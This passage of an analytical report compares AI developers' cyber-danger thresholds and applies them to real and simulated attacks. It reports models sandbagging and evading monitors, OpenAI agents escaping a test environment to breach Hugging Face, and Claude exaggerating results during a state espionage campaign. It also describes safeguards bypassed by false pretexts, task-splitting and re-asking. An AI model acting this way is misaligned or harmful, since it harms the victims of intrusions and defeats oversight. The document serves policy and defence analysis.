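OpenAI's justification depends on the rest of the rule, under which the halt is temporary. The framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI argued that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built those safeguards, and that they now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

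To support this, OpenAI considered how Astra could cause severe harm through malicious users or through its own unauthorised actions. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and in tests the model refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI used alignment training and monitors that could stop a task. It also recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face incident by giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

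OpenAI's argument also relied on limiting access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and more defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers got a version that refused more requests and sometimes interrupted legitimate work. OpenAI had measured Astra's hacking ability with Daybreak Blue access, so their version offered less than the test results suggest.

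Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The model's refusal rate was 91.5%, so about one jailbreak attempt in twelve succeeded against the model alone, although OpenAI had other protections. The monitors also read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning. When testers instructed it to, Astra could underperform without detection and sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

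The timing of the statements also helped OpenAI. The duty to halt applies only once a model has reached Critical, and for 25 days OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached it. Some training and testing continued during that time under stricter controls. By the time OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical, it had the safeguards without which it would have had to halt. The two-week pause in training doesn't count as such a halt, because OpenAI explained it in September as a response to the Hugging Face incident.

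OpenAI can reasonably answer that it served the rule's purpose by putting safeguards in place before continuing at full speed, and that it could not honestly have announced a finding after a few days of tests. But this lets the company choose when its strictest duty begins, because it decides when doubt becomes a finding. The framework would be harder to get around if it required a halt as soon as the company could no longer rule out Critical, with exceptions for work on testing and safeguards.

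### The case for and against precautionary wording

The argument for acting early is strong and simple. Suppose that safeguards cost a developer *C*, that the harm they would prevent if the model is at the level is *L*, and that the probability of its being there is *p*. The safeguards are worth applying if

*p* × *L* > *C*

If the safeguards cost a hypothetical $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, they are worth applying whenever *p* is above 5%. A developer that waited for proof would often apply them too late.

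Safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI promised trusted access on 10 December and launched the full programme eight weeks later, on the day it was first needed. Its testers began attacking the new monitor in December, using an earlier model, and spent 3,526 hours on the work, equivalent to more than four weeks of full-time work for 20 people. If OpenAI had started only once GPT-5.3-Codex passed its tests, it would have had to delay the model or release it with protections that hardly anyone had tried to break. The warnings of late 2025 probably made the February release safer, despite the gaps that the testers found.

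The same inequality makes precautionary statements hard to interpret. With the invented numbers, a developer should apply the safeguards whether the probability that the model is at High is 6% or 90%, and its public announcement could be identical in both cases. The official learns that OpenAI thought the safeguards were worth applying, but not whether it thought the model was probably at High, which is what she would most like to know.

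OpenAI forecast High in November, planned for it in December and "treated" GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February. Strictly speaking, the forecast had not come true by then, because OpenAI had not established that the model was at that level, but a casual reader of the three statements could easily think it had. Later evidence showed that the forecast was right. By August, OpenAI was describing previous models as "assessed at" High, and a model that meets Critical can presumably do what High requires.

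There is also a commercial reason to be suspicious of these warnings, since saying that a model is dangerously skilled may impress customers who want a good coding model. The December post described Aardvark, an OpenAI product that finds vulnerabilities, and invited readers to apply for it. Altman announced the High rating on social media as a first for the company. A warning by itself is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was concerned, though none of this shows that it exaggerated.

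The restrictions are better evidence because OpenAI made sacrifices to impose them. It delayed full access to GPT-5.3-Codex for paying developers and exposed itself to an accusation that it had broken the law. In August it paused some of the training and research on its newest models, accepting what it called "great cost and delays". A company interested only in publicity could have issued the warnings without the pauses. The December post is easier to see as partly promotional, since no restrictions came with it.

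On balance, OpenAI was right to act before it was certain, but it could have stated its findings more clearly. With each precautionary rating, it could publish a rough probability that the model is at the level, and later report whether further tests confirmed the rating. Google did the latter when it decided that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below its biology threshold. OpenAI does not appear to have done either for GPT-5.3-Codex. In September 2026, seven months after the release, it still referred to GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had "treated as" High.

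## The three approaches compared on the same attacks

The same attack can fit one company's description of cyber danger, fall outside another's and be unclear under a third, because each description omits different points. The table compares the three descriptions. For Anthropic, it uses the Cyber Operations entry that the company withdrew in February 2026, because its main safety policy has had no comparable cyber wording since then.

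| | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 | Anthropic: Cyber Operations (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Target** | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Task** | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Zero-day exploits, or whole attacks using novel strategies | High-impact attacks | Sophisticated, destructive attacks |
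| **Degree of autonomy** | Automation, with no stated limit on human help | No human intervention, or only a high-level goal from a person | None required | None required |
| **Baseline for comparison** | Existing bottlenecks | None | A world without generative AI | Not stated |
| **Size of harm** | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars (set for the whole framework) | As for High | "Severe scale", with no figure | Not stated |

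No company specifies the type of attacker in its definition, though OpenAI added "small organizations" to its version of High in a companion document. The omission matters most for Google, because how much a model helps depends on who is using it. A model might teach a student to break into hospital networks but add almost nothing to what an intelligence service can already do. The definitions also differ on autonomy. A model that only advises experienced hackers could meet Google's and Anthropic's wording, but not the two conditions OpenAI sets for High.

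### Different meanings of "critical"

Google's only cyber level is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical in what a model has to do, even though Google calls it a "critical capability level". A Gemini model could reach it by helping people carry out damaging attacks, without finding any zero-days or working alone, whereas a Critical model has to defeat hardened systems with little or no human help. If Google announced that Gemini had reached its critical level on the same day that OpenAI announced a High rating, the hospital official would have no reason to think Gemini was more dangerous.

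Her own staff use these words in yet another sense. Security teams grade individual vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, usually on a ten-point scale called CVSS, where a score of 9 or more is critical. Her staff can patch a critical vulnerability in the hospital's e-mail server, but they can't patch a Critical model, because it is somebody else's product. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word more loosely, writing that a model crosses "a critical threshold" by giving low-skilled attackers meaningful help, which is neither company's definition.

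### What the industry agrees on

In a February 2026 report, the Forum compared the cyber thresholds of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The thresholds reflected two concerns, help to non-experts and fully autonomous attacks. The Forum worries about autonomous attacks partly because an operator's time and skill limit a human-led campaign, while an autonomous system could work on many targets at once without a break.

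The developers agree less closely than it appears. Amazon specifies an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and Microsoft refers to low-skilled and medium-skilled attackers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not mention non-experts in their cyber definitions. The Forum also counted Anthropic's Cyber Operations entry as a threshold, although Anthropic attached no safeguards to it and withdrew it eleven days after the Forum's report came out.

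"Significant" uplift is vague, and the Forum also admits there is "limited consensus" on best practice in security, which leaves it unclear how well protected a target has to be. Meta comes closest to specifying this. Its example of a target protected by best practice is a corporate network that is fully patched and requires a second proof of identity at login. The official could check her network against that description in an afternoon, and would find that it falls short because her scanner is no longer supported.

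The Forum suggests that skilled state-backed groups, which the frameworks mostly leave out, may gain less from a model at first and may pay more attention to international norms. It also leaves open whether a developer should add up small gains by many novices or look for one large gain by a single attacker. A developer that adds up small gains would worry about a wave of minor extortion attacks on hospitals, which a developer that doesn't might ignore.

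### The definitions applied to four cases

The next table applies each definition to real and simulated attacks from 2025 and 2026. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording, and no company has issued them. A model may have capabilities that a given attack didn't demonstrate, so "not shown" does not mean that the model was below the level.

| Case | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind's level | Anthropic's withdrawn entry |
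|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude, September 2025 | Probably met | Not shown | Undecided: no estimate of harm | Undecided: "destructive", "hard-to-detect" |
| Mythos Preview on a weakly defended simulated network, April and May 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Undecided: no human attacker and no victim | Undecided: the test did not measure detection |
| Astra models on a hardened simulated network, December 2026 | Probably met | Undecided: "end-to-end" | Undecided: no human attacker and no victim | Undecided: no people watched for intruders |
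| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Met | Undecided: "many" | Undecided: "uplift" has no recipient | Undecided: "destructive" |

The Google column contains no firm answer because Google's definition depends on how much harm a model adds. Neither a break-in nor a simulation can show this without a forecast of what attackers would do next.

### The espionage campaign: GTG-1002

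Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into organisations. The group had about 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

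The attackers chose the targets and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Their software split the campaign into small technical tasks that looked innocent individually, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

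Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. Claude reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's account is credible in outline, but its details, including the percentages, deserve less trust. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, and outsiders can't check the account from what it published. The report names no victims, doesn't explain how Anthropic traced the group to China, and gives none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that another security team could use to look for the same intruders. The 80–90% figure comes from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and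 it is unclear whether it allows for the time the group spent building its software. Anthropic also sells AI for cyberdefence and recommends it in the same report, though a company has little to gain from inventing a case in which its own safeguards failed.

If the account is right, the campaign probably meets OpenAI's High level because it satisfies the condition on vulnerabilities. Claude found and exploited flaws in real organisations' systems, while the people involved mostly approved or rejected what it proposed. Whether that counts as "automating" depends on how much human approval the word allows, but OpenAI rules out human intervention only for Critical. The condition on whole operations is harder to judge. Government agencies and large technology companies sound reasonably hardened, but most of the 30 targets seem to have resisted the attack, and the few that were breached may have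 been the weakest.

The campaign does not show a Critical capability, because people approved the important steps and the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools. Running so many intrusions through copies of an AI model could be considered a novel strategy, but the attackers devised it.

The case also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments. Five days after Anthropic published its summary of the campaign, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold partly because the model made too many mistakes for sustained operations. The model GTG-1002 used also made frequent mistakes, but the group still got into several organisations because it had many targets and people to check the results.

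Google's older wording set the threshold at making high-impact attacks ten times cheaper. If labour was the attackers' only cost and Claude reduced it in proportion to its share of the work, doing 80% of the work would make the attack five times cheaper, and doing 90% would make it ten times cheaper. Only the top of Anthropic's range therefore reaches Google's old threshold. Model fees, the cost of the attackers' software and the time spent checking false claims would reduce the saving, as would Google's use of 2024 AI tools as the baseline.

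Google's current wording requires an estimate of the harm AI added, but Anthropic doesn't say what the stolen data was worth. A well-funded state group could presumably have carried out some of these intrusions without AI, and only the others would count toward Google's threshold.

Anthropic's own entry is no easier to apply. Copying files is hardly "destructive", and whether the campaign was "hard-to-detect" depends on whose detection counts. Anthropic detected it by monitoring its own service, but does not report whether any victims had also noticed it.

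The campaign provides little evidence about help to non-experts, the concern the Forum found most often. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups may now be able to do something similar, but the attackers it observed were a professional team that could build the software to run Claude. The Forum says the frameworks neglect this kind of attacker.

### AISI's simulated networks

A simulation can't show harm, but it lets outsiders see what the model faced. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation of a small company network, called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

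AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

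| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
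| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more would arise by chance in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The results on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, make a real improvement more likely. They also show that such systems are not beyond the model. The earlier version's failure on this range in April was little evidence that they were, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

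The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The model also started with a foothold inside the network. AISI, like Anthropic in its system card, therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

One way to reach OpenAI's High level requires reasonably hardened targets, and the attack on AISI's range doesn't qualify because the network was weakly defended. We can tell this only because AISI described the target, which OpenAI's framework does not do. The range can't show whether the model meets OpenAI's condition on vulnerabilities, because its builders planted the flaws. Mythos Preview's exploits for flaws in real software, such as Firefox, are better evidence on that condition.

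Google's old autonomy level, which covered much cheaper attacks on weakly defended organisations, fits this result best. It set no figure for the saving, but the tenfold saving in Google's other level can serve as a guide. At Google's assumed salary of $500,000 a year, 20 hours of an expert's time cost about $4,800, so a tenfold saving would reduce the cost of each completed attack to about $480. Each run could then cost at most $144 if 3 in 10 succeed, or $288 if 6 in 10 do. AISI's posts in April and May do not give the cost of a Mythos Preview run, but AISI later put the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

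Anyone who knew the price could finish this calculation, then debate what it omits, such as the cost of gaining access to the network and the alarms that failed runs would set off on a live network. No similar calculation exists for the definition Google now uses.

#### A harder network

Zero Energy, the cyber range in AISI's December results, addresses several objections to The Last Ones. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The models' goal was to take control of the research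 section through its administrator account, and AISI gave them no hints.

The designers had also planted no way in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, though a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

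AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' potential, since a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But two problems with the setup made the test easier than AISI had intended. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than planned, which AISI described as "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The success rate might fall if both problems were corrected.

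The network also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the clutter of a working organisation. These differences limit how far the result applies to a hospital, but because clutter can either help an attacker or slow one down, it is unclear whether the result is too high or too low.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right condition for judging a capability threshold, but it makes the result a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

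Zero Energy probably satisfies OpenAI's High level. For Critical, it bears on the condition about novel strategies:

- **Novel:** AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour that none of its earlier ranges had produced.
- **Hardened:** AISI itself describes the network this way, though it had no security staff.
- **High-level goal:** the models received only an objective, but obtaining control of a named account is a narrower objective than "steal this company's research".
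- **End-to-end:** the runs started inside the network and stopped at control of it, before any theft or damage.

The verdict stays open mainly because of the last point. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both meet Critical. Zero Energy adds to the evidence OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September, which mostly concerned zero-day exploits, by testing whether a model can plan its way through a whole network.

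It helps much less in judging the models under Google's definition, because AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker. It also doesn't settle whether the intrusions were hard to detect, as Anthropic's example requires, because no people were watching.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh gave the official a more useful assessment than a rating. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, though he wrote that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he takes the simulation seriously because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

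### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face without a malicious user directing them. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) describes the incident as an AI model completing an entire attack by itself in the real world, using vulnerabilities it had discovered.

Of the attacks in the table, this one most clearly matches High. The vulnerabilities were useful enough for a real intrusion, and no person guided it. The attack is not evidence about Astra, which OpenAI says was not involved, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

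Whether the Hugging Face attack meets OpenAI's Critical threshold remains undecided, since one victim is not "many" systems. The condition on novel strategies is also a poor fit, because it is written for cases where a person gives the model a high-level goal and the model works out the attack. The agents at Hugging Face had a different kind of goal and attacked in pursuit of it. OpenAI's wording does not strictly cover a model that decides to attack without being told to, though such a model may be more worrying than one that follows orders.

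Google's definition fits even less well, because it is based on the uplift a model provides, and nobody received any in this case. All three companies treat unauthorised action by models separately from help to attackers. This is sensible because the two dangers call for different safeguards. Identity checks on customers, for example, would not have protected Hugging Face.

In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI describes a similar incident in its own testing. Agents in a cyber evaluation went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access so that they would have an attacker's usual tools. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs the tests. These safeguards all constrain the people running the model,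 whom none of the definitions mention.

### What the definitions leave out

GTG-1002 used a generally available product. Mythos Preview was much more capable, but only selected partners could use it. An official who ranked the two systems by capability alone would have worried about the wrong one in the short term. Anthropic made much the same distinction when it described Mythos Preview as a sign of where capabilities are heading and contrasted it with the generally available models that attackers misuse today. Access can also vary between users of one model. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so the model's "Critical" classification doesn't describe what any particular customer can access.

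Restrictions on access also lose their effect once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 a run compared with $85 for Opus. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 by watching for misuse and banning accounts, but a developer can't do either once a model's weights are public.

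Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI is more cautious about such forecasts, because the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026. Either way, the official should treat restricted access as time to prepare.

The definitions also omit what attackers want. The NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If that is right, the danger to a hospital will grow mainly through people who already attack hospitals. Only Google's definition can account for this, because it uses expected harm, which depends on how many people attempt attacks. But Google would have to estimate that number, and the hospital's records of past attempts might be a better guide than anything a model developer knows.

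Detection is the largest gap in the evidence. Nobody was trying to catch the models in either of AISI's two office networks, and Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 does not cover what the victims saw. Mathur reports that AISI lists detection among the barriers between a test result and a real attack, where the attacker has to get in and then avoid or outpace any team that is watching. Speed may matter as much as stealth. A 15.4-hour run that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 10 a.m. on Saturday, and the model would not need to hide if nobody at the hospital reads alerts at weekends.

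The official's staff install most patches within a month, which might once have counted as reasonable hardening. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and to take internet-facing systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them. Hospitals will find this hard because they have to keep medical equipment running. A threshold that refers to "hardened" targets therefore shifts as defenders patch faster, and two hospitals with the same software can fall on different sides of it if one patches faster than the other.

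Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several of them to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding vulnerabilities, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and help from insiders. The last two are relevant to hospitals, which have a lot of physical equipment and many insiders.

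Comparable tools may also help attackers more than defenders. An attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, but a hospital has to confirm each finding, fix it and check that the fix hasn't disabled something a ward depends on. Even if an excellent model found 200 real vulnerabilities, a hospital with two overworked engineers could still have most of them unfixed a month later.
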